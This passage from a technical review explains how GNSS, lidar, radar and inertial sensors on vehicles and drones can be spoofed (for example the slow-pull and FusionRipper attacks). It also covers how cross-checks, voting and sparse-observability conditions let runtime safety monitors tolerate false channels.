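With a range of 100 metres and an attacker 30 metres away, this is 467 nanoseconds. Lidars measure time in nanoseconds, so the equipment that beat the drop counter would be far too slow. An attacker who fires blindly, as in high-frequency removal, would be easy to catch. A lidar that measured 300,000 points a second and withheld 1% of its pulses would make 3,000 such tests every second.

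A silent interval can reveal an attack, but it cannot recover the hidden obstacle. More complex challenges are harder to imitate. *Who is in Control?* (2020) randomises a radar's chirps, and *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) adds random pulse strengths to a lidar's timing fingerprint. None of these tests stops a mirror or an electronic reflector, because both return the sensor's own signal.

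### Distance bounding needs a partner

Physics does limit a relay in one respect, since no signal travels faster than light. Distance bounding turns this limit into a proof. A verifier sends a random challenge by radio, and a device with a secret key returns an answer that depends on both the challenge and the key. If the answer arrives after a time *t* and the device needs a known time *p* to reply, its distance is at most

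*c*(*t* − *p*)/2.

If a device answers after 300 nanoseconds and spends 100 of them on processing, it is within 30 metres. A relay that adds 50 nanoseconds makes it seem 37.5 metres away. The relay cannot make the device seem nearer, provided that nobody can predict the answer or send part of it early. The processing time has to be very steady, because an error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres.

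Satellite positioning cannot work this way because its signals travel in only one direction. A relay can delay all the signals equally, and the receiver will mistake the delay for an error in its own clock. In a two-way exchange, the verifier times both the outgoing signal and the reply on the same clock. Motallebighomi and colleagues regard one-way ranging as the basic flaw in satellite positioning and suggest that a carefully designed two-way system could be secure.

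This could work well for a geofence. If a drone must stay within 100 metres of a trusted beacon, a measured distance below 100 metres proves it is inside, and a relay can only cause a false trigger. Three beacons in a triangle around a flat area can protect a full position. Any false position inside the triangle is closer to at least one beacon than the true position is, so an attacker who can only add delay cannot fake it.

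A braking monitor needs a lower limit on distance, but distance bounding gives only an upper limit. The dangerous error is judging an obstacle to be farther away than it is, and added delay causes that error. With distance bounding, a car could establish that another vehicle is at most 37.5 metres ahead, but the vehicle might be much closer.

Most obstacles can't take part in authentication, because a pedestrian or a crate has no secret key and reflects whatever reaches it. Shin and colleagues point out that the correct response can't be known in advance, since it is what the sensor is there to measure, and that the attacker receives the sensor's signal too. Even if every car carried a suitable device, a monitor could not treat the lack of an answer as proof of an empty road.

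### Signed markers

A designer could add a digital signature covering the marker's code, width and surveyed position. This would prevent an attacker from inventing a new marker or turning one marker into another by changing a few cells. The signature would prove the data's origin and integrity, as OSNMA does for satellite navigation data.

However, a photograph of the marker also copies the signature. A copy printed at half the size still carries a valid signature for a width of 20 centimetres, and a copy on another wall still carries a valid signature for the original wall. The signed information is true of the genuine marker, but the signature does not show whether the camera is viewing that marker or a copy.

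An electronic display that keeps changing its signed code would defeat an old photograph. An attacker could still film the display and show the video live on a second screen. The delay would be hard to detect, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second cannot resolve delays shorter than 33 milliseconds, and light travels 10,000 kilometres in that time. Radio distance bounding with the landing pad could at least confirm that the pad is nearby. The drone would still need a way to check that the marker it sees is on that pad and not beside it.

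### What remains after authentication: jamming

Authentication helps a receiver decide which signals to reject, but it cannot recover signals that a jammer has drowned out. The European GNSS Service Centre states that OSNMA does not protect against jamming.

An OSNMA receiver that misses a key can calculate it from a later one by hashing, so a brief interruption only delays authentication. If jamming lasts longer, the receiver loses the satellites and has nothing to authenticate. Once the jamming stops, it can use the orbit data it has already checked, as long as they are still valid. If it needs new data, it may have to wait 90 seconds or more for the full sequence. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1,350 metres in 90 seconds.

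Accepting only authenticated positions also makes spoofing more like jamming. The receiver rejects the false signals but may be unable to pick up the genuine ones beneath them, so the monitor has no position and must start its fallback. This is better than missing a trigger, but it lets an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle do so without breaking the cryptography.

Stronger signals address jamming more directly. Business Aviation Insider's article *3 Emerging Technologies to Outsmart Aircraft GPS Spoofing/Jamming* describes positioning from satellites in low orbits, 400 to 1,200 miles up. With equal transmitting power, their signals would arrive roughly 100 to 1,000 times stronger than those from GPS satellites because they are closer. A jammer that now reaches 250 kilometres, like the one near Kaliningrad, would reach about 8 to 25 kilometres against these signals. Iridium, a satellite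 operator, already offers a chip that uses its low-orbit network. Honeywell expects its own system, which can combine such signals with other sensors, to take a few more years to reach business aircraft.

Adaptive antennas help too, but an array with *N* elements can cancel interference from at most *N* − 1 separate directions. Both measures force the jammer to come closer, use more power or use more transmitters. That may not be very difficult when the target is a drone near the ground and the jammer is a few hundred metres away.

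## Cross-checking one sensor against another

A relay can pass on a signed satellite signal unchanged, but it does not change what a vehicle's wheel sensors and accelerometers measure. Comparing sensors that work on different principles can therefore reveal a false position even when the signal's content is authentic. The check fails if the error stays below the alarm threshold or if the same false signal reaches both sensors.

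### Residuals and thresholds

Engineers can compute residuals between different sensors as well as between satellites. If GNSS puts a car 103 metres along a road and its wheel sensors predict 100 metres, the residual is 3 metres. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much the two sensors usually disagree. Engineers divide the residual *r* by its usual spread, the standard deviation *σ*, and square the result:

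*q* = (*r*/*σ*)².

The monitor raises an alarm when *q* exceeds a threshold *T*. With several residuals, *q* = **r**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**r**, where **r** lists the residuals and the matrix **S** describes how large they usually are and how they vary together. If the ordinary errors follow a bell curve, *q* follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the probability that noise alone will push *q* above any chosen threshold.

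*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) gives 3.841 as a common threshold for a single residual. Ordinary noise exceeds it in 5% of readings. This does little harm if the software only discards those readings, but a monitor that took ten readings a second and started its fallback at every alarm would start it every two seconds on average.

Raising the threshold to 23.9 cuts false alarms to one in a million readings, or about one every 28 hours, but it also allows larger attacks to go undetected. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the smallest residual that sets off the alarm grows from 1 metre to 2.4 metres. An attack that shifts the residual by exactly 2.4 metres has about a 50% chance of going undetected in any single reading, because noise is as likely to reduce the residual as to increase it.

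### RAIM: comparing satellites with each other

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) applies this test inside a GNSS receiver. The receiver adds up the squared residuals at its best-fitting position. With a single constellation, it needs at least five satellites to detect that one is faulty and at least six to identify and exclude it (Joerger and Pervan, 2016, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*).

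With *n* satellites and four unknowns, the sum has *n* − 4 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the measurements can disagree. For ten satellites, the sum averages 6 under ordinary noise and exceeds 22.5 once in a thousand tests.

Aviation engineers judge such a test by its integrity risk, the probability that the position error exceeds a set limit without triggering an alarm. They choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, then check whether the integrity risk is low enough. The calculation weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs. If a satellite fault affects one landing approach in 100,000 and the test misses one dangerous fault in 1,000, the risk is one in 100 million. That figure is low mostly because faults are rare, which offers no protection against a deliberate attack.

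Classic RAIM also assumes that at most one measurement is faulty at a time, as Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains. Newer versions allow for several faults, but a spoofer can falsify every signal consistently, and the algebra shows why no number of satellites then helps. Near the receiver's position, its measurements are approximately

**z** = **Hx** + **v**,

where **x** contains the position and clock error, **H** describes the satellites' directions and **v** is noise. The receiver computes its residuals by multiplying **z** by a matrix **R** that removes everything a change of position or clock could explain, so **RH** = 0. An attacker who wants to shift the solution by **Δ** changes the measurements by **HΔ**, and

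**R**(**z** + **HΔ**) = **Rz**.

The residuals are exactly what they were before the attack, as in the earlier example of a receiver moved 100 metres east.

Psiaki and Humphreys call RAIM a rudimentary defence. It catches a spoofer who doesn't try to make the false signals consistent with one another, and it may also catch a takeover that captures only some of the signals.

To detect a consistent attack, the receiver needs information from outside GNSS. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) proposes adding inertial sensors and signals from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. It allows for the possibility that the wireless signals may be false too, which is sensible because an attacker who can imitate a satellite can probably imitate a Wi-Fi access point.

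### A slow pull

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second checks GNSS against odometry, which adds up the car's movements from wheel and steering measurements. It compares the two estimates of how far it has moved over the last 10 seconds. The car covers 200 metres in that time, so odometry that drifts by 1% of the distance is off by 2 metres. To avoid constant false alarms, the designer sets the alarm threshold at three times that error, or 6 metres.

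A spoofer now pulls the GNSS position sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The two sensors disagree by 5 metres over 10 seconds, so the alarm does not sound. If the car steers by GNSS, it drifts in the opposite direction, like the hovering drone. Shen and colleagues calculate that a car in the middle of its lane on a local road leaves the pavement after deviating by about 0.9 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the car would drift that far in 1.8 seconds.

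Changing the comparison period would not help. The odometry error grows by 0.2 metres per second and the tolerance by 0.6, three times as much, so a pull of 0.5 metres per second stays within the tolerance over any period. The alarm never sounds, and after a minute the position is wrong by 30 metres.

Better odometry slows the attacker down. With a drift of 0.15%, the tolerance would grow by only 0.09 metres per second, and a pull that stayed within it would need at least 10 seconds to use up the lane margin. The attack would still succeed eventually, because odometry measures only the car's movement, not where it started. To limit the total error, the monitor needs a second measurement of position, such as the distance to the painted lane lines.

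A detector's success rate is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own. The designer has to compare the largest error that can go undetected, including the error that builds up before the fallback takes effect, with the margin *m* in the braking rule or the distance to the edge of the lane. Ten metres of spare room around a geofence would give the same car 20 seconds before the 0.5-metre pull became dangerous, which helps only if something else detects the pull in that time.

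### Adding up small residuals

A monitor can catch a slow pull by adding up test results over time instead of judging each one alone. Suppose a false signal shifts each measurement's residual by half a standard deviation. No individual reading looks unusual, but over 280 readings the sum of the squared normalized residuals rises from an average of 280 to 350, an increase of about three standard deviations.

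Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2016), in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*, analysed a test that compares GNSS with high-grade inertial sensors on a Boeing 747 during final approach. The test uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter also estimates the inertial sensors' errors, which an attacker can exploit by making the false position drift very slowly at first. The filter then attributes the disagreement to inertial sensor error and adjusts the accurate inertial readings to match the false signal.

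Tanıl and colleagues derived the worst possible attack by a spoofer who knew the aircraft's exact position at every moment. They calculated the probability that the altitude would be wrong by more than 10 metres without an alarm. For attacks shorter than 135 seconds, the probability was below one in ten million. It rose to about six in a million at 140 seconds and approached certainty as the attack lengthened towards 210 seconds.

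When the spoofer's tracking was slightly inaccurate, with a typical error of more than 4 millimetres, the risk instead stayed below one in a billion for every attack length tested. Gusts and control inputs constantly shake an aircraft, and its inertial sensors register each movement at once. The false signal has to reproduce all these movements, so the spoofer's tracking errors show up in the residuals.

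This is a strong argument for inertial checks on aircraft, though it rests on calculation. Tanıl and colleagues also modelled the tracking error as independent noise in each reading. A slowly changing error would look more like ordinary drift and would probably be harder to detect.

Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022) tested a related check on ground-vehicle data, some of it from consumer-grade inertial sensors. The check uses the phase of the satellite signal, which is precise enough to reveal very small movements. They inserted artificial worst-case attacks into recordings from open and built-up areas, and the check detected them within two seconds. That is fast, but a car can drift out of its lane quickly. If detecting the pull of 0.5 metres per second took the full two seconds, the car would already be a metre off course.

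### How long inertial navigation can stand in

Once a monitor has rejected GNSS, it can continue on inertial navigation for a while. An accelerometer with a constant error *b*, called a bias, gives a position error after time *t* of

½*bt*².

The table compares a bias of 1 mg, a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, with that of the much better sensor in Tanıl and colleagues' analysis.

| Time without GNSS | Error with a 1 mg bias | Error with a 0.01 mg bias |
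|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 5 mm |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | 18 cm |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 18 m |

With the 1 mg sensor, a car would use up its 0.9-metre lane margin in 13.6 seconds, and a drone would use up a 10-metre geofence margin in 45 seconds. That is enough time for a controlled stop or landing, but not to finish a journey.

Real errors are usually larger, because other faults add to the bias. If the estimate of which way is down is off by 0.06 degrees, part of gravity appears as another 1 mg of sideways acceleration. An initial speed error of 0.1 metres per second adds 6 metres in a minute. Wheel sensors can help a car considerably, because their error grows with the distance travelled and so stops growing when the car stops.

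Inertial navigation also keeps any error in its starting state. If a slow pull has already moved the position estimate by 5 metres, switching to inertial sensors preserves that error and adds drift. A monitor could instead go back to a stored state from before the attack, but it would have to know when the attack began. Murphy (2026) points out in *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation on interference, that even airliners, with their expensive sensors, use inertial navigation as a fallback only for outages of limited duration.

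### FusionRipper: when the filter rejects the honest sensor

Self-driving cars usually combine several position sources, so a false GNSS position should not be enough on its own to misdirect the car. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption on the localization software in Baidu's Apollo. Its Kalman filter combines GPS, inertial sensors and a lidar that matches its scans to a stored map. A chi-square test rejects any reading that lies too far from the filter's current estimate. In Baidu's own tests on real roads, the software's position error was about 5 centimetres.

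Combining the sensors did offer protection. The first false GPS reading could move the position estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five lidar readings corrected it before the next GPS reading arrived. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging attack in each 10-second stretch of a recorded drive, and in 76% of the stretches the deviation never reached the 0.9 metres needed to leave the road.

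In 14% of the stretches, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The lidar matching was uncertain at these moments, so the filter gave GPS more weight. The estimate moved towards the false position until the filter rejected the correct lidar readings as outliers.

For example, suppose the filter is set up for lidar readings that differ from its estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the spoofer has already dragged the estimate 0.3 metres off course, a perfectly accurate lidar reading gives *q* = (0.3/0.1)² = 9. This exceeds the threshold of 3.841, so the filter rejects the reading. Because the test compares readings with the filter's own estimate, it can reject the accurate readings that would correct a wrong estimate.

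The team's attack, FusionRipper, holds a small constant offset until the car visibly drifts, which shows that the filter has become uncertain, and then increases the offset rapidly. Shen and colleagues applied it to six recorded drives, starting from every possible moment. Given two minutes, it pushed the estimate far enough to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and far enough to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

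Those percentages use the best attack settings for each recording, which a real attacker would not know. With settings chosen from other drives, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Shen and colleagues changed the GPS positions in the data without transmitting any signals, and no real car went off the road in their tests. They also assumed that the attacker followed the victim and tracked it to within centimetres. However, five of the recordings lacked a lidar map, so the team gave the filter the true position instead of the lidar's, which should have made the attack harder.

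A monitor should compare the sources before the filter combines them. In a successful attack, GPS and lidar disagreed by metres while the combined estimate showed little uncertainty. A monitor could have detected the disagreement by comparing the two directly or by counting how many lidar readings in a row the filter had rejected. An outdated map can cause the same pattern, so some of these alarms would be false.

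Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera to check whether the car is still between the lane lines, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) also considers lane detection as a defence. The camera supplies the second position measurement that the slow-pull example lacked. But lane paint wears away, cars change lanes on purpose, and attackers can fool cameras too. Lane detection also often relies on a neural network, so the monitor would again depend on learned perception. Even if the check caught every attack, the car would still lack a reliable position, perhaps in the middle of a motorway.

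### False walls and an inertial check

Lidar can also be the sensor that gives false readings. Many robots estimate their movement by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). This matching is normally hard to disturb in places with many walls and corners. D-SLAMSpoof, an attack by Nagata and colleagues, disturbs it even there by injecting a false flat or L-shaped wall and moving it towards and away from the sensor.

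The matching software ignores pairs of points that are farther apart than a set limit, for example one metre. The attack worked best when the false wall moved just under that limit between scans. Like the slow pull, it succeeds because each step stays within the limit.

D-SLAMSpoof caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of simulated attempts, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. The simulations used three SLAM programs and 100 attack locations on each of three courses. In indoor tests with a real VLP-16 lidar, the attack succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts. Nagata and colleagues expect random timing and pulse fingerprints to make it less effective.

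Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the direction and speed of travel from the lidar with those from inertial sensors and wheels. It combines the two differences into one number. When that number passes a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the lidar position and relies on the other sensors. After the attack, it restarts the lidar matching and joins the new path to the old one. In simulation, it had a precision of 0.96 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of attacks it detected).

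Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If attacks made up half of that data, these figures would imply a false alarm in about 4% of normal cases. At that rate, only about one alarm in 43 would be genuine on a robot that is under attack for one moment in a thousand. False alarms matter less if they only switch the robot to inertial navigation for a few seconds than if they start an emergency stop.

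Nagata and colleagues found that the defence suppresses abrupt errors. They chose its settings on one course and tested them on others, but they say good settings are hard to find when the route is unknown. They also cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road. A false wall that produced a small, steady error might stay below the threshold long enough to do that.

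### Envelopes learned from normal driving

A designer may not know in advance what an attack will look like. *Safety envelope for security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) proposes learning what normal operation looks like. The method uses data from a system that is not under attack to find an envelope, a region of states that the system does not normally leave. A detector runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when the measured state falls outside the envelope.

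An envelope can capture relations that a designer would overlook, such as the one between engine power, slope and acceleration, and it needs no model of the attacker. However, it describes what is normal rather than what is safe. If GNSS and odometry normally differ by up to 0.6 metres per second, the pull of 0.5 metres per second stays inside the envelope even as it takes the vehicle off the road. A skid on ice falls outside the envelope, although every sensor may be working correctly. The training data also have to cover enough conditions, because a detector trained only on summer driving would treat the first snowfall as an attack.

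### Comparing lidar, radar and camera

Position checks compare two estimates of the same quantity. Obstacle sensors are harder to compare because they detect different things. Radar may receive only a weak echo from a pedestrian, fog shortens a lidar's range, and a camera needs light. These sensors therefore often disagree even when no one is attacking them.

When two sensors do detect the same object, the residual test works well. Suppose a lidar reports a wall at 25 metres and a radar reports it at 20, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres. The residual has a standard deviation of 0.51 metres, so *q* is about 96, far above even the strict threshold of 23.9. The test doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, but the monitor can use the shorter distance until the sensors agree again.

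If only one sensor detects the object, the monitor has no second distance to compare, and the designer has to choose a rule. A monitor that brakes when any sensor reports an obstacle is hard to stop from braking for a real one, because an attacker has to hide the obstacle from every sensor. But a phantom obstacle on any one sensor stops the car. A monitor that waits for two sensors to agree ignores a phantom on one sensor, but it also misses a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects. The number of sensors needed depends on how many the attacker can reach.

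Software that merges the sensors makes this choice less visible. According to *SoK*, an attack on one sensor gets through the merging step only if its error dominates the others. The review's example is a phantom car injected into the lidar of a system that also has a camera. Placing a phantom within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult, but a moving phantom farther away can make the car brake hard if the software tracks it and predicts a collision. A monitor that uses closing speed makes a simple prediction of the same kind.

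A camera usually needs a learned perception network to recognise obstacles. One compromise is to let the camera start the fallback but never cancel it. A mistake by the network could then cause a false trigger, but could not override an obstacle detection from lidar or radar.

### Sound attacks on inertial sensors

Most of these checks use inertial sensors as the trusted reference because they need no outside signal. But the small, cheap ones in drones and cars contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch can make it vibrate. Because the sensor samples at fixed intervals, a fast vibration can look like a slowly changing or even constant acceleration, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film.

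A false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² would shift the computed position by 5 metres in 10 seconds, ten times the effect of the 1 mg bias. To hide a spoofed GNSS position, the attacker would have to make the false acceleration match the false movement moment by moment. The attacker in the simulated marker attack that evaded two detectors had direct access to the data and could do this, but it would be far harder with a loudspeaker.

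Causing disagreement is easier, since any strong disturbance is enough. Loud sound could set off the alarm and force the fallback while GNSS is working correctly. The sound source has to be close or very loud, and its pitch has to suit the particular sensor. Padding, filters, irregular sampling times and a second inertial sensor of a different design all make the attack harder.

### Shared causes of error

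A cross-check works only if an attack changes one side of the comparison more than the other. Suppose a false signal adds an error *e* to the first sensor and a fraction *α* of that error to the second. The residual is then

(1 − *α*)*e*.

If the second sensor is fully independent, *α* is 0 and a 6-metre alarm catches errors above 6 metres. If it picks up 80% of the first sensor's error, the same alarm misses errors of up to 30 metres. If it picks up all of the error, the alarm never sounds.

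Inertial navigation drifts, so many systems continually correct it to match the GNSS position. A false GNSS position therefore corrupts the inertial estimate too. *Effect of GNSS Spoofing on GNSS-IMU Data Fusion-based Vehicle Pose Estimation* (2025) combined inertial data from a real drone flight with GNSS tracks that diverged increasingly from the true path. The false tracks noticeably distorted the estimates of the drone's speed and especially its orientation, even though the inertial measurements were genuine.

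Airliners have the same weakness. The *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) tells crews whose inertial system has a hybrid mode to deselect it, which removes the GPS correction. A monitor should likewise keep one inertial solution that GNSS never adjusts, even though that solution will drift.

Vehicles often take the time from GNSS and use it to timestamp other sensors' readings, a dependency that is easy to overlook. At 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond error in one sensor's timestamps looks like a 1-metre position error. A single false time signal that caused a larger jump could make the monitor discard good lidar and radar readings as out of date, even though those sensors have nothing to do with positioning.

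Murphy reports that many functions on Boeing aircraft use GNSS time without cross-checking it. Event recorders on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s recorded signs of GPS interference on about 30% of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. Of the affected flights, 9% had errors in the date or time. Receivers recovered from 77% of these errors, compared with 94% of signal losses. A monitor can avoid most of this risk by measuring intervals with its own quartz clock, which is accurate enough to compare readings taken a few milliseconds apart.

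Sometimes the shared cause is the sensor itself, as when the learned controller and the monitor use the same lidar. If an attack has removed a pedestrian's points from the lidar data, their agreement is no evidence that the road is clear. A shared map or power supply can have similar effects.

Designers can look for such links by tracing each side of a comparison back to its signals, clocks, maps and corrections, and marking anything the two sides share. They may have to trace far back, as with the weather radar that got its position from an airliner's terrain computer. They should then test the complete vehicle with false signals, because a diagram can omit connections nobody knew about. Murphy notes that the aircraft's existing cross-checks were designed for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing has not been quantified.

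## How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

A cross-check can show that two sensors disagree, but the monitor still has to decide whether to start the fallback. Whether it can decide correctly depends on how many channels are false and on what the others measure.

### Voting on one distance

Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 15 metres per second, so it must brake for anything within 20 metres. Its lidar reports an obstacle at 30 metres and its radar reports one at 15 metres. If either sensor could be false, the two readings alone don't show which one is. A third sensor that also reports 15 metres shows that the lidar is false, provided that at most one of the three sensors is false.

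With only two sensors, a monitor that acts on the nearer reading will still trigger when it should as long as one sensor is accurate, but a single false reading can stop the car on an empty road.

A monitor with *n* channels can be set to brake when at least *k* of them report an obstacle within the trigger distance. An attacker then has to falsify more than *n* − *k* channels to prevent a necessary stop, or *k* channels to force an unnecessary one.

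| Channels | Reports needed to brake | False channels tolerated without a missed trigger | False channels tolerated without a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of channels, a designer can only increase one kind of protection by reducing the other. Tolerating *q* false channels in both columns takes at least 2*q* + 1 channels. A sensor that misses the obstacle counts toward *q* even if it has not been spoofed or jammed.

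### Voting with intervals

Working sensors rarely give exactly the same number, so *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most *q* of *n* sensors are false, the true value lies in at least *n* − *q* of the intervals. The method finds every point that meets this condition and returns the smallest interval that contains them all. Computers use a refined version to choose between internet time servers.

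Suppose a lidar puts an obstacle at 24 to 26 metres, a radar puts it at 25 to 27, and a spoofed third sensor reports 10 to 12. Only the points from 25 to 26 lie in two intervals, so the monitor can safely use the near end, 25 metres, as the distance. An attacker could instead report 23 to 25 metres, which overlaps the lidar's interval and lowers the near end to 24. Whatever interval the spoofed sensor reports, the near end stays between 24 and 25 metres.

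The reason is that if *n* − 2*q* is at least 1, every group of *n* − *q* sensors includes an honest one. Any point that the method accepts therefore lies in the interval of at least one honest sensor. The same counting argument appears in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021).

Accuracy drops before this guarantee fails. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors with one to seven of them faulty, and Marzullo's method performed well only when at most a third were faulty. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable in a braking monitor, because a safe lower limit on the distance matters more than a precise value.

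### Sensors that measure different things

A vehicle's sensors don't all measure the same quantity, so they can't simply vote. A wheel sensor measures speed, for example, while GNSS measures position. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the counting argument to such systems. They assume a linear model,

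**x**(*t* + 1) = **Ax**(*t*), **y**(*t*) = **Cx**(*t*) + **e**(*t*),

where **x** is the state, **y** lists the readings, and **e** is whatever the attacker adds to them. The matrix **A** describes how the state changes in each step, and **C** describes what each sensor measures. Known commands to the motors or brakes don't affect the result, because the monitor can subtract their effect.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that a monitor can always recover the state despite *q* false channels if and only if every pair of different states produces different readings on more than 2*q* channels at some point during the observation. Error-correcting codes, such as those in AprilTags, follow the same rule. A decoder can always correct five wrong cells only if every pair of codes differs in more than ten.

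A car on a straight road, whose state is its position and speed, might have two position channels (GNSS and a lidar matched to a map) and two wheel-speed sensors. If two possible states differ by 5 metres in position but not in speed, only the two position channels can show the difference. Tolerating *q* false channels requires more than 2*q* channels that show the difference, so this car can't tolerate even one. A third independent position channel would help, but ten more wheel-speed sensors would not.

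Fawzi and colleagues also showed that a linear system can tolerate false data on fewer than half of its channels, and that almost all linear systems reach the largest whole number below half, which is one for a system with four channels. The car tolerates none because "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, whereas a wheel sensor's coefficient for position is exactly zero. A designer therefore has to do the calculation for the actual vehicle.

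*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) introduced sparse observability, which expresses the same condition in terms of removing channels. A system is 2*q*-sparse observable if the monitor can still work out the state after losing any 2*q* channels.

### The condition for a runtime monitor

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) connects state recovery to safety, a slightly different goal, for Simplex designs. Its theorem covers monitors that start the fallback only when the true state is in the trigger set, so that they never interrupt the main controller unnecessarily. Such a monitor can keep the system safe against *q* false channels if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable.

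The proof, which has two directions, shows why the monitor must be able to lose 2*q* channels when the attacker controls only *q*.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose two states both fit the readings, each with its own set of at most *q* supposedly false channels. Together, the two sets contain at most 2*q* channels, and both states agree with all the other readings. Those other channels are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same. The monitor has therefore found the true state, and the ordinary Simplex proof applies.

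To see that it is necessary, suppose the condition fails. Then some change in the state shows up on only 2*q* channels or fewer. Al-Eryani calls this a hidden direction, and the attack uses it as follows:

1. The main controller, which the attacker can influence, moves the system along the hidden direction until it is unsafe.
2. The attacker controls half of the channels that would show the change and cancels it there.
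3. The other half honestly report the change.
4. The monitor now has two explanations. Either the system is unsafe and the attacker controls the first half, or it is safe and the attacker controls the second half.

Both explanations involve at most *q* false channels and predict the same readings. A monitor that must not interrupt a safe system therefore can't interrupt this unsafe one. More computing power or a better detector would make no difference. The lidar and radar that reported 30 and 15 metres are the simplest case, with *q* = 1 and two channels.

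The theorem rests on several assumptions, and they matter to different degrees for vehicles:

- The system is linear, and the monitor has a correct model of it and can switch without delay. Real vehicles meet this only approximately.
- The attacker controls the same channels throughout. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who switches between channels can defeat systems that withstand a fixed attack. For a vehicle, this could mean false GNSS on one street and false lidar returns on the next.
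- The measurements contain no noise. Only the sufficient direction needs this, because noise can't help a monitor distinguish two states that produce identical readings.
- The main controller can actually reach the unsafe state along the hidden direction. This held in 9 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tried and failed where the system had too few actuators. A car or drone would usually meet it, since crossing a lane line or a geofence is an ordinary movement.

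The attack also needs an accurate model of the system. When Al-Eryani gave the simulated attacker a model with random errors of 1%, enough of the change appeared on channels the attacker did not control for the monitor to detect it in 92% of trials. This defence is probably weaker for a vehicle's position, because a constant offset of 5 metres does not grow, so the attacker does not have to predict how it will change.

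### Recovering only what safety depends on

A monitor only has to detect whether the system is close to danger, which may not depend on the whole state. Al-Eryani's second theorem replaces the full state with a safety output, the part of the state that appears in the safety rule. The monitor doesn't have to distinguish between states that have the same safety output.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, simulate a vehicle on a flat surface with two sensors for its position and two for its speed along each of two axes. With one false sensor, the monitor may be unable to determine the position, since only two sensors measure it along each axis. It can still determine the speed, because an error in speed would also show up as a growing difference in the position readings. The vehicle can therefore guarantee that it obeys a speed limit, but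 this condition alone does not guarantee that it stays within a geofence.

The same reasoning applies to a braking monitor, which needs the distance to the obstacle and the closing speed but not the car's position on the map. A GNSS spoofer therefore controls none of the channels the monitor needs.

Al-Eryani's own example is a mobile phone network. Its state is the load on each of six cells arranged in a ring, where load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours. A learned controller balances the load, and the system becomes unsafe when a cell is overloaded. Six channels carry data from phones, which an attacker can obtain cheaply, and two carry counts made inside the base stations. The network tolerates one false channel if the safety rule covers all six cells, two if the rule covers a single cell, and three if it covers only the total load. A rule covering three cells still tolerates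 only one, so the benefit of a narrower rule depends on which quantities it covers.

### Trusted channels

Another way to relax the condition is to limit which channels can be false. An attacker with a bag of phones can't alter a counter inside a base station. If the trusted channels can determine the safety output by themselves, the monitor can ignore the others, however many are false.

The mobile network reaches this threshold at three trusted counters, when it can tolerate all six phone channels being false, up from one with two trusted counters. Placement also matters, since two adjacent trusted counters worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a rule, because another network could give the opposite result.

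Few vehicles could cross this threshold. Inertial and wheel sensors are hard for a distant attacker to reach, but their position estimates drift. Distance bounding with three beacons might give a drone a trusted position for its geofence until someone jams the beacons. A braking monitor has no such option, because every sensor that detects a pedestrian depends on signals from outside the car.

### Five monitors under the same attack

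When a system does not meet the condition, more than one state fits the readings, and the monitor needs a policy for choosing between them. Al-Eryani simulated five monitors on the mobile network, using noise-free measurements and an attacker who controlled two channels, one more than the network can tolerate. A load deviation above 1 means overload.

| How the monitor decides | Highest deviation | Fallback starts | Stayed safe? |
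|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one state that fits, and the attacker determines which | 52.9 | never | no |
| Finds a best fit to all the readings | 0.770 | step 14 | yes |
| Starts the fallback when the possible states disagree | 0.228 | step 5 | yes |
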